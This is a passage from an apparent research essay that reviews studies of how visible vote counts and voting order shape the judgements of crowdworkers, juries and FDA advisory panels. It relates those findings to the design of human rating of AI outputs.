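Workers may be influenced more by which answer is leading than by the size of its lead. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019), Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman asked Mechanical Turk workers to pick the best answer to real questions about English. Some workers saw the answers in random order without scores. Others saw random scores that they believed were votes from earlier users, with the highest-scoring answer at the top.

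When there were two answers, workers who saw no scores chose the top one less than half the time, compared with 58% of the time for workers who saw scores. But once the researchers took an answer's position into account, the size of its score made no significant difference. Because they had always sorted the answers by score, they could not completely separate the effects of position and score. Still, the result suggests that much of the bias may come from moving the leading output to the top of the screen, and that a tally would have less effect if the outputs stayed in random positions.

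In the 2020 experiment by Burghardt and colleagues, some workers saw an invented "more popular" label on the top answer. The results also hint at who follows such labels. The researchers fitted a model in which each choice is a random guess, an automatic choice of the top answer, or a choice of the answer closer to the worker's own estimate. Their published figures imply the following shares.

| Type of choice | Without the label | With the label |
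|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 28% | 8% |
| Automatic choice of the top answer | 4% | 19% |
| Based on the worker's own estimate | 68% | 73% |

In this model, the label mostly influenced people who would otherwise have guessed. Their individual accuracy didn't fall, since a guess is right only half the time. But their guesses no longer cancelled out, so the combined result could get worse.

### What raters do after a run of similar answers

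Nobody seems to have tested the effect of showing raters of AI outputs a tally of their own choices either, such as "You preferred system A in 13 and system B in 7". But researchers have studied how people's earlier decisions affect their later ones when they can rely only on memory.

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, examined decisions by asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. All three groups were less likely to decide one way if they had just decided that way, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the cases. The researchers consider the best explanation to be the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of similar results is unlikely to happen by chance and so must soon end. A judge who has just granted asylum several times might expect the next applicant's case to be weak, and so judge it to be weak. Chen and colleagues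 report that the effect was stronger after longer runs, among less experienced people, and when incentives for accuracy were weaker.

In tasks with two possible answers, annotators are also less likely to give an answer if they have just given it. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) reanalysed two datasets. Workers judged whether one sentence followed from another in the first, and which of two events happened first in the second. The published coefficients imply that if a reasonably accurate worker gives a particular answer 50% of the time when their last answer was different, they would give it only about 46% of the time in the first task, and 36% in the second, when their last answer was the same.

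Scores can show the opposite effect. Mathur and colleagues also analysed ratings of machine translations on a 100-point scale and found that a high score for one translation slightly raised the score for the next. Translations after a high-scoring one received scores 0.18 standard deviations higher than those after a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all the workers had seen the translations in the same order. The effect weakened as good workers got further through a batch, perhaps because they had settled on how to use the scale.

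Other studies of scores disagree about the direction of the effect. Thomas and colleagues describe an experiment by Scholer and others in which judges' labels were about 0.3 points lower on a four-point scale after a run of good documents than after a run of bad ones. In an experiment by Shokouhi and others, judges who started with a perfect document were more likely to call the next one perfect. In Bing's data, judges who started a session with a "perfect" label used that label about 47% more often than usual afterwards. Part of that increase could be because lenient judges are more likely to start with that label.

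For pairwise votes, which resemble yes-or-no decisions more than scores, this research predicts that raters who see their own tally will lean away from the system they have favored. Someone who has preferred system A 13 times out of 20 may feel that B should win next. The formula for the underdog effect, *p* + *k*(*S* − 0.5) with a negative *k*, also fits this case if *S* is A's share of the rater's own votes. If the rater would choose A 65% of the time without the display and *k* is −0.3, A ends up with about 62% of the votes. The same happens to raters who prefer B, so every rater's preferences look weaker than they are. The better system would still win, but by too small a margin, and adding more raters would not correct this.

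The value of *k* is unknown, and it depends on why people swing. Chen and colleagues could not completely rule out a contrast effect, in which a strong case makes the next one look weaker. If contrast causes the swing, it comes from the quality of the previous item, and displaying a tally should add little. If the gambler's fallacy causes it, the count itself matters, and displaying a running total such as 13 to 7 could produce a larger swing than memory alone.

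## What may a jury's count reveal before the verdict, and does it change votes?

Jurors, like raters, judge evidence that others are judging too, and courts have had to decide who may know how the votes stand. In the United States, deliberating jurors may count their votes as often as they like, but a federal judge may not ask them for the count. Before deliberations begin, the traditional rule forbids jurors to discuss the case, so they have no votes to count.

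Courts based these rules mostly on beliefs about how jurors behave. Researchers have since tested some of those beliefs on real juries and in the laboratory.

### When the judge asks how the jury divides

The ban on asking comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brasfield v. United States* (1926), an appeal against convictions for conspiring to possess and transport alcohol during Prohibition. After the jury had failed to agree for some hours, the judge asked how it was divided numerically. The foreman answered nine to three, without saying which side had the majority. The Court overturned the convictions because of the question alone, although the defence lawyers had not specifically objected to it.

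The jurors presumably knew their own count already, so only the judge learned anything from the answer. The Court held that the question generally tends to coerce a divided jury, and that its effect depends on circumstances the judge cannot properly know. The Court did not explain how the coercion works, but normative influence is the most likely explanation. Three jurors holding out against nine, for example, may suspect that the judge is losing patience with them. The Court cited no measurements and called the influence "serious although not measurable".

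The Court later explained that the *Brasfield* ban rested on the Court's power to supervise the federal courts, not on the Constitution, and federal appeals courts have refused to overturn state verdicts automatically on the same ground. A count can also come out after the verdict is announced. In one case in which the U.S. Department of Justice filed a brief, a juror disagreed with the verdict that had just been announced. The judge kept asking the other jurors, which revealed the split, and the defendants challenged the decision to continue.

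Judges may still ask a deadlocked jury whether more discussion would help. In *Lowenfield v. Phelps*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1988, a Louisiana jury had to choose between death and life imprisonment for a man it had convicted of murder. When the jurors said they could not decide, the judge had each of them write down their name and whether more deliberation would help. Eight said yes and four said no. Some had misunderstood the question, so the judge reworded it, and 11 then said yes and one said no. The judge repeated the instructions to the jury, which chose death 30 minutes later.

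The majority of the Court found no coercion. It reasoned that the judge had asked whether more deliberation would help, not how the jurors would vote on the sentence, and that the answers to these questions were independent. Their independence is doubtful here. The jurors knew that a deadlock would mean a life sentence, so anyone who favoured life had a reason to say that more deliberation was pointless. The 11 to 1 answer may have given the judge a fair idea of the vote on the sentence.

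Justice Marshall, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, thought the polling was worse than in *Brasfield* because the judge had polled the jurors twice, learned their names, and ended up with one identifiable holdout instead of three anonymous ones. The majority left open the possibility that other combinations of polls and instructions could count as coercion. *Jury Coercion in Capital Cases* says the Court has been "dangerously unclear" about where the limits are.

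### The Allen charge

A judge may also urge a deadlocked jury to keep deliberating, an instruction known as an Allen charge after *Allen v. United States* (1896). In that case the trial judge had told jurors in the minority to consider the majority's views and ask themselves whether their own were reasonable. The Supreme Court approved the instruction, reasoning that jurors who disagree with a large majority should listen to it with some distrust of their own judgement.

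This is an argument for informational influence, since it depends on the other jurors being as honest and intelligent as the holdout. The judge in *Lowenfield* gave a milder instruction than the original, addressing all the jurors, not just the minority, and telling them not to give up an honest belief merely to reach a verdict or because others disagreed.

*Allen* and *Brasfield* are compatible, because *Allen* concerns what jurors may learn from each other's votes and *Brasfield* concerns what the judge may learn. A judge who knows the count can cause a problem by then giving the charge. If the count is 11 to 1, the charge is in effect addressed only to the holdout. A dissenting justice made this point when a similar case, *Romine v. Georgia*, reached the U.S. Supreme Court. In *Lowenfield*, the jury had asked for further instructions, so the holdout had no reason to think that the poll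 had prompted them. In *Romine*, the justice argued, the holdout would have inferred from the charge that the judge was exasperated with her.

A rating supervisor can create the same situation without showing a tally. Suppose the supervisor sees that one of twelve raters disagrees with the rest on most items, and reminds all twelve to read the guidelines carefully. The other eleven will probably ignore the message, but the dissenting rater, if they know they are in the minority, may start voting with the others.

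### Arizona lets jurors talk during the trial

The ban on early discussion guards against a different danger, that jurors may state an opinion to each other before hearing both sides and later feel bound to defend it. In a civil trial the plaintiff, the side that is suing, presents its evidence first, so jurors who talk at that point have heard only one side.

In 1995 Arizona lifted the ban for civil trials. Its jurors may discuss the evidence during breaks, as long as all of them are in the jury room and they reserve judgement about the outcome. So they may talk about whether a witness was lying, but not take a vote. The committee that proposed the change wanted it for criminal trials too, but the state's supreme court allowed it only in civil ones.

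Supporters of juror discussion during trial expected jurors to understand the evidence better, and opponents expected them to make up their minds too soon. *Speaking rights* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and Munsterman, 2002) reports a field experiment in four Arizona counties that tested both predictions. The courts randomly assigned civil trials to allow or forbid discussion, and the researchers collected usable questionnaires from 85 trials that allowed discussion and 76 that forbade it.

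The jury's verdict matched the judge's view of the evidence in 82% of trials that allowed discussion and 86% of trials that did not, which is not a significant difference. Jurors in the two groups began leaning towards one side at about the same stages and changed their minds about as often.

These results are hard to reconcile with a very large effect, but they are consistent with a moderate one. By a rough calculation, agreement with the judge could be anywhere from 15 points lower to 7 points higher with discussion. The two groups also behaved more alike than the instructions intended. Of the juries allowed to talk, 31% reported that they had not, and 14% of jurors under the ban admitted talking to other jurors.

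More surprisingly, juries that were allowed to talk during the trial reached unanimous verdicts less often in Arizona, where only three quarters of a civil jury must agree. The verdict was unanimous in 29% of juries that talked during the trial, 38% of those that were allowed to but didn't, and 49% of those that were forbidden to. Overall, about 32% of the juries allowed to talk were unanimous, and chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 32% and 49%. If early talk mainly made jurors conform, unanimous verdicts should have been more common among juries allowed to talk.

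Hannaford-Agor and colleagues attributed conflict among jurors to complex cases, closely balanced evidence and domineering jurors, and found no separate effect of discussion once they allowed for these. But the trials where early discussion was banned happened to be slightly more complex, so complexity alone should have made their juries less unanimous. Jurors who talk early may find out how much they disagree and have more time to prepare their arguments.

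### What the cameras recorded

*Juror Discussions During Civil Trials*, by Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues, uses unusual evidence: recordings of 50 civil juries, which the Arizona courts let the researchers film both during breaks and while the jurors deliberated. Questionnaires filled in after a trial can't show what jurors said during it.

The researchers counted every explicit statement about who should win or how much money the plaintiff should get. At least one juror made such a statement in 22 of the 35 juries that had permission and an opportunity to talk. None did in the 13 comparable juries under the ban, excluding one that a bailiff had wrongly told to start deliberating. In one trial, a juror asked the group whether anyone would award the plaintiff nothing. Another juror asked whether this was a preliminary vote, was told it was not, and asked again. Others then said they were keeping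 an open mind, and the informal poll ended.

Jurors were also lax about the other conditions. *Inside the Jury Room* (Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues, 2003) reports that jurors often talked when some members of the jury were absent.

Jurors' early opinions mostly favoured the defence, even though the plaintiff spoke first. Of 135 statements about liability, 89 were for the defence and 34 for the plaintiff, and jurors made 79% of all their verdict statements after at least one defence witness had testified. In 11 of the 20 trials where the researchers could compare early statements with the final vote, some jurors changed sides.

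Plaintiffs won 64% of the 28 trials with discussion and 67% of the 12 without, but 12 trials are far too few to detect any but a very large effect. More worryingly, among trials with discussion, judge and jury agreed on who should win in 21 of the 22 with six or fewer early verdict statements, but in only 6 of the 10 with nine or more.

That pattern doesn't prove that stating an early opinion misled anyone, because close cases probably provoke both more argument and more disagreement with the judge. The judges rated two of the four disputed cases as evenly balanced. In the other two, the jurors had assumed that the plaintiff could recover nothing if both drivers were at fault, and learned only at the end that they could divide the blame. Diamond and colleagues think explaining this at the start would have solved the problem. Raters who discuss items before they understand the scoring rules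 could go wrong in the same way.

The recordings also show jurors correcting each other's factual errors through discussion, which a tally cannot do. The researchers compared jurors' conversations in five complicated trials with the trial record. In one trial, jurors asked each other about facts or disputed them 95 times, and the group reached the correct answer in 89 of those exchanges. For example, when one juror asked whether an expert witness was the man with dark hair, another replied that he was the silver-haired one. A rater who has misread a spreadsheet and sees a tally of "8 to 2" learns that others disagree, but not which cell to recheck.

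### An experiment in which early discussion did matter

Kerr and Jung (2018) found a large effect of early discussion where the Arizona studies had found none. They ran simulated trials so that they could give many juries the same evidence. They let some mock juries but not others discuss the case between the plaintiff's evidence and the defendant's. The two groups' rates of verdicts for the plaintiff differed by 26.5 percentage points overall, according to Palo Alto University's summary, *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation*.

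Jurors who had discussed the case partway through the trial gave more weight to what they heard afterwards, which is the opposite of the bias that courts feared. Kerr and Jung suggest that these jurors treated the earlier evidence as already covered, so their final deliberations concentrated on the rest.

Paying more attention to later evidence need not help the defendant, even though the defence presents second, because the defendant's own witnesses can do badly and so help the plaintiff. Kerr and Jung varied both when the strong evidence appeared and which side it favoured, so they could separate the two effects. Field researchers had looked for a general tilt towards the plaintiff, so they would miss a bias whose direction changes from trial to trial. If discussion raises the plaintiff's chance from 50% to 76.5% in half of all trials and lowers it to 23.5% in the other half, plaintiffs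 still win 50% of the time overall, even though discussion has changed the outcome of many trials.

This is the same problem that makes an unchanged average poor evidence about running tallies, as in van de Rijt's experiment with honest counts.

The field experiment's comparison with judges is somewhat more likely to detect bias, because a verdict that strays from the evidence in either direction should match the judge's view less often. But it would not have detected this bias reliably. Kerr and Jung used cases in which the two sides were evenly matched. Judges could easily decide such cases either way too, so a changed verdict is about as likely to match the judge's opinion as to contradict it. And if only a quarter of real trials are that close, a 26.5-point effect in those would change fewer than 7% of all verdicts, too few to detect in 161 trials.

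Kerr and Jung's result is limited because their jurors had one short discussion at the exact midpoint of the evidence, whereas one of the filmed Arizona trials had 85 ten-minute periods in which jurors could talk. If jurors talk often, no block of evidence might feel finished to them. Kerr and Jung concede that other timings could weaken the bias, but they consider the traditional ban the safest choice until someone shows this.

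Most ratings of AI outputs don't build up over time in this way, because each item is complete when the rater sees it. The risk is greater when experts spend weeks forming one overall opinion of a system. If they meet halfway to compare impressions, they may treat the first half of their evidence as settled and judge the system mainly on the second half.

### Straw polls in the jury room

Jurors may vote at any time once deliberations begin. Academy of Management Insights' *The Best Way to Take Straw Polls before Group Decisions* mentions a study in which two thirds of juries took an unofficial vote within the first 30 minutes. The filmed Arizona juries first voted after about 20 minutes on average, whether or not they had discussed the case during the trial.

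How a jury takes a straw poll can affect the count. In 1988 and 1989, the psychologist James Davis and colleagues published studies of mock juries whose members voted aloud one after another. They examined the order of voting and the timing of the poll, and found that a run of identical votes could sway the people who voted next. A straw poll taken around the table can therefore overstate how many jurors reached the same view independently. Having all jurors write down their votes before anyone speaks prevents this influence.

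The form of the vote may matter too. In an experiment published in 2022, Johnson, Awtrey and Ong asked 93 groups of students to work out which of three terrorism suspects was the most dangerous. No student had all the information about any suspect, so the groups had to pool what they knew. Each group took a straw poll by one of three methods, discussed the suspects, and voted again. In plurality voting, each student chose one suspect; in ranked-choice voting, each put the suspects in order; and in multivoting, each divided ten votes among the suspects.

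| Method of straw poll | Correct in the straw poll | Correct in the final vote |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6% | 31% |
| Ranked choice | 7% | 32% |
| Multivoting | 30% | 45% |

Johnson recommends multivoting, but with only 31 groups per method, the gap between 31% and 45% could easily be due to chance. The table also suggests that multivoting helped before anyone saw a count, since groups that used it started 24 points ahead of the plurality groups and finished 14 points ahead. Johnson's explanation is that dividing ten votes makes people think harder at the start. Since every group took some kind of poll, the experiment can't show whether a straw poll is better than none.

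A tally doesn't show how strongly each voter favors their choice. A student who divides ten votes 6 to 4 is nearly undecided, but under plurality voting that student's vote looks the same as one from a student who is certain. Similarly, if eight raters slightly prefer the left answer and two strongly prefer the right one, the screen shows "8 to 2", and the next rater may take that for a clear win.

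### Nine votes, ten votes

Until 2018, most felony trials in Louisiana required only ten of the twelve jurors to agree, either to convict or to acquit. If neither side had ten votes, the jury was hung. Davenport and Winet (2022), in *Pivotal voting*, studied 1,960 jury decisions from 2011 to 2016 for which a newspaper, *The Advocate*, had collected the votes. Fewer than 1% of the juries ended with nine votes to convict, one short of the threshold, while 17% ended with ten.

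Davenport and Winet think that the juror who could supply the tenth vote, whom they call a pivotal voter, often does so to keep the group from failing to reach a verdict. If they are right, some jurors who doubt a defendant's guilt vote to convict anyway, and not only because they want to agree with the majority. Pressure to conform should push juries to twelve votes, whereas jurors who want to reach a decision need only ten.

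But juries may simply stop when they get to ten votes. Suppose a jury starts with eight votes to convict, and good arguments win over the doubters one at a time. The jurors have to keep talking until they reach ten, when they can deliver a verdict. Every such jury would be recorded at ten and none at nine, even if each juror voted sincerely throughout.

The low number at nine votes is also less striking than it looks, because very few of these juries hung. About 92% of the decisions were convictions and 7% were acquittals, which leaves roughly 1% for all the splits from three to nine votes combined. Whatever makes hung juries rare will produce a sharp jump between nine and ten votes. The cause could be pivotal voters, but it could also be persuasion, strong evidence or prosecutors who drop weak cases. Davenport and Winet themselves warn that differences in evidence or in the make-up of juries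 could explain the pattern.

Final counts can't separate these explanations because they don't record how a jury reached them. Recordings of deliberations could, by showing whether the tenth juror had changed their mind or merely given in. *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (Diamond, Rose and Murphy, 2005) drew on real civil deliberations to question the trend away from unanimous verdicts, but no comparable recordings seem to exist for the Louisiana juries.

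### Testing the tenth vote in the laboratory

In Davenport and Winet's experiments, stopping is impossible because each participant votes only once. In the first, 261 people learned that another participant had received $1.00 to share with someone and had kept $0.80. Each person was one of four judges voting on whether to fine this participant 19 cents, and saw that the other three had voted two to one for the fine.

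For half of the participants, three votes were enough for a decision, so a vote for the fine would impose it and a vote against would pass the case to another group. For the rest, a decision required all four votes, and because the judges had already split, the case would go to another group however the participant voted. Everyone saw the same 2 to 1 count, so conformity to the count can't explain a difference between the two conditions.

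A second experiment reversed the count, with two judges against the fine and one for it. A third experiment, with 1,633 people, used panels of twelve that needed ten, eleven or twelve votes.

| Votes already cast | Share who joined the majority if their vote could settle the case | Share who joined the majority if it could not |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 for the fine | 60% | 40% |
| 2 to 1 against the fine | 74% | 73% |
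| Between 8 to 3 and 11 to 0 for the fine | 60% | 47% |

In the first and third rows, people voted for punishment more often when their vote could bring it about, so stopping does not fully explain the results. The middle row is a problem for the theory that people vote with the majority to spare the group a failure. That theory implies they should do the same for acquittals, as Davenport and Winet had predicted. The middle row's estimate is precise enough to make an effect as large as the 20 points in the first row very unlikely.

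The researchers suggest this may be because punishing someone is an act, while acquitting is a decision not to act. They also report that the effect appeared for both answers in a trivia game, so it doesn't require punishment. A wish to avoid indecision therefore seems to affect some group decisions and not others, and nobody has established which.

The first row could also mean that the pivotal votes were the more sincere ones. A participant whose vote can't settle anything has less reason to think about it. Perhaps 60% of people really wanted the fine, and some of those in the other condition voted carelessly or avoided looking harsh because their votes couldn't change the outcome.

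The third experiment gives some evidence against this. Half of its participants saw the other votes only after rating how much the person deserved punishment, and average ratings in the two conditions were almost identical, at 3.43 and 3.50 out of 7. Among the other half, who saw the votes first, people whose vote could settle the case gave an average rating of 4.17, compared with 3.70 for those whose vote could not. Davenport and Winet conclude that pivotal voters persuade themselves to take a harsher view. The difference is modest, but careless voting in the other condition wouldn't explain it, because participants gave the rating separately, before they voted.

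In the third experiment, an extra vote for the fine had no significant effect on what people did, after allowing for whether the participant could settle the case. This is consistent with Asch's finding that a majority of three was about as powerful as one of fifteen. But it is not strong evidence that the size of a majority doesn't matter, because every panel had at least eight votes on the same side. In the tally-weight model with *w* = 0.3, one more vote out of eleven would raise support by about 3 points, and the experiment was too imprecise to rule out an effect of that size.

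People may avoid casting the vote that leaves a group undecided because they expect to be blamed for it. In a final study, 505 people read about juries and judged the last juror to vote. They held a juror who blocked a conviction more responsible for the outcome than one who completed it. The gap was 0.3 points on a seven-point scale when the count was 6 to 5 and a majority sufficed, but about 1.8 points when the count was 11 to 0 and the jury had to be unanimous. A lone holdout can therefore expect most of the blame, which fits the Supreme Court's concern in *Brasfield* about jurors in the minority.

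The sharp drop in the Louisiana figures is probably due in large part to juries stopping once they had ten votes and to hung juries being rare in general. The experiments make it plausible that some pivotal jurors also voted to convict against their first judgement, but they don't show how many. Fining a stranger 19 cents is very different from sending someone to prison, and the participants never met the other judges.

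### Raters don't have to reach a verdict

Like jurors, raters can treat a majority as evidence and may worry about what someone in authority will think of a dissenter. *Brasfield* suggests that what supervisors know matters as well as what raters see. An evaluator who hides the tally from raters but lets a team leader ask "who voted for B?" has not removed the pressure from authority.

The main difference between juries and raters is that a jury has to produce one answer. If it can't, the parties may have to go through another trial, and the jurors may feel that they have wasted everyone's time. Raters don't have to agree. A 6 to 4 split is a good result, and a developer can learn something from it that a unanimous vote would hide. Experiments on juries therefore probably overstate the pressure on a rater who sees a tally, at least where that pressure comes from the need to reach a verdict.

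*Should juries deliberate?* (2017) argues against free, unstructured deliberation, partly because it destroys the independence that makes a majority of many people more reliable than one person. But a juror who faces eleven opponents can ask for their reasons, and jurors in the filmed juries often corrected each other's mistakes. A rater who sees only a count loses some independence without hearing any reasons.

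Some rating projects do have thresholds, which makes the comparison closer. For example, in the vaccine study by Schroeder and colleagues, a label normally counted only if three of the five annotators chose it. Suppose a project requires three matching votes and sends unresolved items to extra raters. A fourth rater who sees "2 to 1" is in nearly the same position as the participants in Davenport and Winet's first experiment, because one more vote for the leading answer would close the item. Davenport and Winet recommend concealing votes in groups with such thresholds, so that nobody knows whether their vote will decide the outcome.

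Hiding the votes from raters would not remove the effect of the stopping rule. If the software closes an item as soon as three raters agree, many items will end with exactly three votes for the winner, even when every rater judges honestly and sees no votes. An analyst therefore can't tell from the cluster at three votes whether a tally influenced the raters, just as no one can tell from the Louisiana counts why a tenth juror voted to convict.

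## What happens when expert panels see each other's votes or scores?

Expert panels resemble raters of AI outputs more closely than juries do, because panel members don't have to agree. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a difficult decision about a new drug or medical device, it may ask a committee of outside doctors, statisticians and patient representatives to vote on it. Until 2007, committee members voted aloud in turn, so most heard other votes before giving their own. They now generally vote simultaneously, and researchers have used the change to estimate how much hearing other votes influenced members.

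### Why the FDA stopped voting in turn

Under the old procedure, the chair picked someone to begin, and that person announced a vote and explained it before the next member spoke. Everyone who voted later had therefore heard at least one other opinion. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes the transcript of a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, in which the doctor picked to start said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one".

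The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) gives several reasons for voting simultaneously. Members might follow the votes before theirs, perhaps without noticing, especially if those votes were nearly unanimous. A passionate audience could add to the pressure. Remarks during the vote could sway people who had not yet voted, or change what the question seemed to mean, so that the last member was answering a different question from the first. The FDA cited two theoretical papers on the danger of following earlier votes, one of them Banerjee's work on cascades, but no measurements from its own panels.

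The guidance recommends a full discussion before the vote and no discussion during it. Afterwards, someone reads out each member's name and vote, and members may explain their reasons. The FDA decided against secret ballots because it wants to know which expert holds which opinion. Simultaneous voting stops members from using earlier votes as evidence, but it doesn't remove normative influence, because a member who expects to cast the only "no" knows that the whole room will soon hear it.

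The FDA's website still listed the guidance as final in February 2026, but the guidance only recommends simultaneous voting and does not require it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, based on interviews with 30 current and former members in 2024, recommends revising the guidance to "eliminate sequential voting", so some panels may still vote sequentially. Panel meetings have also become rare. There were only seven in 2025, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, and the drug panel that met on 30 April 2026 was the first in nine months.

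### How many votes followed earlier votes?

Newham and Midjord collected more than 10,000 votes that panel members cast on new drugs between 1996 and 2014. Panels that voted in turn were unanimous on 48% of questions, compared with 29% for the later panels that voted simultaneously. Members who voted in turn may have copied each other, but the later questions may also have been harder.

To separate these possibilities, Newham and Midjord built a model in which some members judge only from their own reading of the evidence, while others also consider the votes so far. Both kinds vote yes if they think the probability that "yes" is the right answer is above a threshold, which the researchers estimate at 58% on average.

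Suppose a member has no opinion beforehand, and the trial data suggest a 40% probability that the drug deserves a yes, which is odds of 2 to 3. Judging alone, this member votes no. But if the earlier votes favour a yes by odds of 3 to 1, they triple the member's odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, and the member votes yes. A member who put the probability at 20% from the data alone would reach only 43% and still vote no.

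Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of the members were willing to take earlier votes into account, but that only 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, meaning that the earlier votes changed how the member voted. The second figure is lower because the earlier votes usually agreed with the member's own opinion or were too weak to change it.

The simultaneous votes show how often members agree when nobody can copy, which helps the researchers work out how reliable members' own judgements are. In the model, a member's private impression is wrong about 20% of the time. The evidence of herding comes from the order of the sequential votes. If members follow each other, a vote should depend on the votes just before it, whereas if they ignore each other, yes and no votes on a given question should come in no particular order.

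Members who voted in turn matched the previous vote about 6 percentage points more often than members who voted simultaneously, after allowing for differences between questions and between members. Newham and Midjord consider this consistent with herding but not conclusive, so they needed the model. The voting order followed the seating plan, and they found no link between a member's place in the order and characteristics such as education.

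Nine percent is about one vote in eleven, but it can make many more panels unanimous, because a panel with one or two dissenters becomes unanimous once they change their votes. In the researchers' simulations of questions on which yes and no were equally likely beforehand, 25% of sequential panels were unanimous, compared with 9% of simultaneous panels. An evaluator who trusts unanimous items most would therefore be relying on the items where copying is hardest to detect.

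Temporary members were more willing than regular members to follow earlier votes (55% versus 38%). Newham and Midjord suggest that people become harder to influence when they attend often. If so, raters newly recruited for each batch would probably copy more than a permanent team would.

In the simulations, simultaneous voting was also more accurate than sequential voting. Its advantage was larger when members had poor information, and when those who followed earlier votes wrongly assumed that everyone before them had judged independently. These results come only from the model, as Newham and Midjord did not check whether the real panels had been right about the drugs.

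### Did members copy votes or discuss too little?

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* proposes that much of the change happened before anyone voted. It covers 1,091 voting questions from 563 meetings on drugs and medical devices between 1999 and 2016. Unanimity fell from about 45% to 26% after the switch. After adjusting for differences in products, questions and committee members, the fall is smaller, from 44.5% to 32.1%. Unanimity matters in practice because the FDA followed 97% of unanimous recommendations but only 82% of those with a majority.

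The proposed explanation is that members put more effort into the discussion when they vote simultaneously, because they can't wait to hear other people's votes and reasons before voting and have to ask during the discussion instead. This should produce livelier discussions that cover more aspects of a drug, and members who have heard more considerations have more grounds to disagree.

To test this, the researchers measured how varied the language of each meeting was. Their software placed every word in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together, and calculated the volume the meeting's words filled. After the switch, the words spread out about 3% more per dimension. Members also addressed a larger share of their questions to each other by name (9.9%, up from 8.0%) and divided the speaking time more equally.

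The researchers then estimated how much of the fall in unanimity came from this greater variety. They worked in log-odds, a scale on which separate effects can be added. More varied discussion accounted for a fall of about 0.27, or 52.5% of the total. Other factors, such as less copying, accounted for the remaining 0.25, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that vote herding is at best an incomplete explanation.

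But their estimate does little to rule out herding. The 0.25 has a standard error of 0.23, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, a range that includes both zero and 0.52, the entire fall. The 52.5% also assumes that no hidden factor causes both varied discussion and split votes. Difficulty is an obvious candidate, because a puzzling drug gives a panel more to talk about and more to disagree about, whatever the voting rule. The researchers controlled for several signs of difficulty, such as whether the FDA had given the drug a special designation, but they couldn't measure it directly.

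Newham and Midjord's estimate has the opposite weakness, because their model leaves out the discussion. It assumes that members' private impressions were equally reliable and equally independent under both voting rules. If limited discussion before 2007 left everyone with the same incomplete picture, members would have agreed more often without copying anyone, and the estimate could include some of that agreement as herding. The order of the votes reduces this risk somewhat, since a shared picture should affect the first voter as much as the last. The true share of herd votes may therefore be lower than 9%, but this objection doesn't explain all of the herding.

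Both processes probably contributed, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much each one did. Raters who work alone have no discussion to improve, but the same incentive may have made Eickhoff's crowd workers read less carefully when they could see the votes so far.

### Did the panels give better advice?

It is usually difficult to test whether an expert panel was right, but drugs have a record after approval. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* followed 215 drugs that a panel had recommended and the FDA had then approved. It looked for drugs that left the market because of safety or efficacy problems, and for boxed warnings, the FDA's strongest label warnings.

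| What happened after approval | Panel voted before the switch | Panel voted after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Drug left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drug approved without a boxed warning later received one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Drug approved with a boxed warning later received a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The panels recommended 72% of the drugs they considered after the switch and 67% before it, so they had not simply become stricter. But the study can detect only mistaken recommendations, because a good drug that a panel wrongly opposes rarely reaches the market.

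All three rates fell, although there had been more time for problems with the older drugs to emerge. After the researchers adjusted for time on the market, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant. They estimated that fall at 94%, compared with 73% before the adjustment, but the estimate is based on only 20 warnings, so its exact size is unreliable.

A further complication is that the FDA gave 39% of the drugs a boxed warning at approval before the switch and 53% afterwards. Better discussions may have helped panels to spot dangers in time, as the researchers believe. Or the FDA may have become quicker to demand warnings for unrelated reasons, which would have left fewer risky drugs without one. Counting new and strengthened warnings together avoids some of this problem, and the rate still falls, from 29% of drugs to 14%. The later drugs do seem to have had fewer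 unexpected safety problems, but the evidence that the voting rule was responsible is much weaker.

### What else changed around 2007?

Every committee was supposed to switch at the same time, so no group kept the old rule for comparison. Anything else that changed around 2007 could be responsible for some of the difference. For example, the FDA was tightening its limits on members' conflicts of interest. It later became far more selective about which drugs it sent to a panel. According to the Federation of American Scientists, panels considered 55% of approved drugs in 2010 and 6% in 2021. If mostly hard cases remained, later panels would have split more often under any voting rule.

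To try to rule out such explanations, the researchers separately looked at only the three years on either side of the switch, compared meetings with the same chair, and examined committees on which at least three quarters of the members had served both before and after. The main results held each time. That makes a slow trend less likely, but another reform in the same year could still have contributed.

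The analysis also needs a clearer date for the switch than the sources provide. The researchers used the transcripts to date it to 1 August 2007, but the FDA didn't issue its draft guidance until 19 November. Pink Sheet's *Stand Up and Be Counted*, a trade report on a panel that met that December, describes members finding new electronic voting devices beside their microphones and suggests that not every committee had adopted the procedure. At 23 later meetings, members voted by raising their hands, which lets people look around before they vote. Such errors would tend to make the effect of the switch look smaller than it was.

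Newham and Midjord compare the same two periods as the other study, and many of the same meetings. The two studies found similar falls in unanimity, so this is weaker confirmation than similar results from two separate agencies would be.

### Do early speakers shape the majority?

Transcripts from one panel suggest that simultaneous voting doesn't remove all of the influence members have on each other. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examines divided votes at meetings of the FDA's panel on heart and circulatory devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats had them speak later in the discussion were more likely to end up in the minority. When the panel voted in turn, later voters were also more likely to be in the minority.

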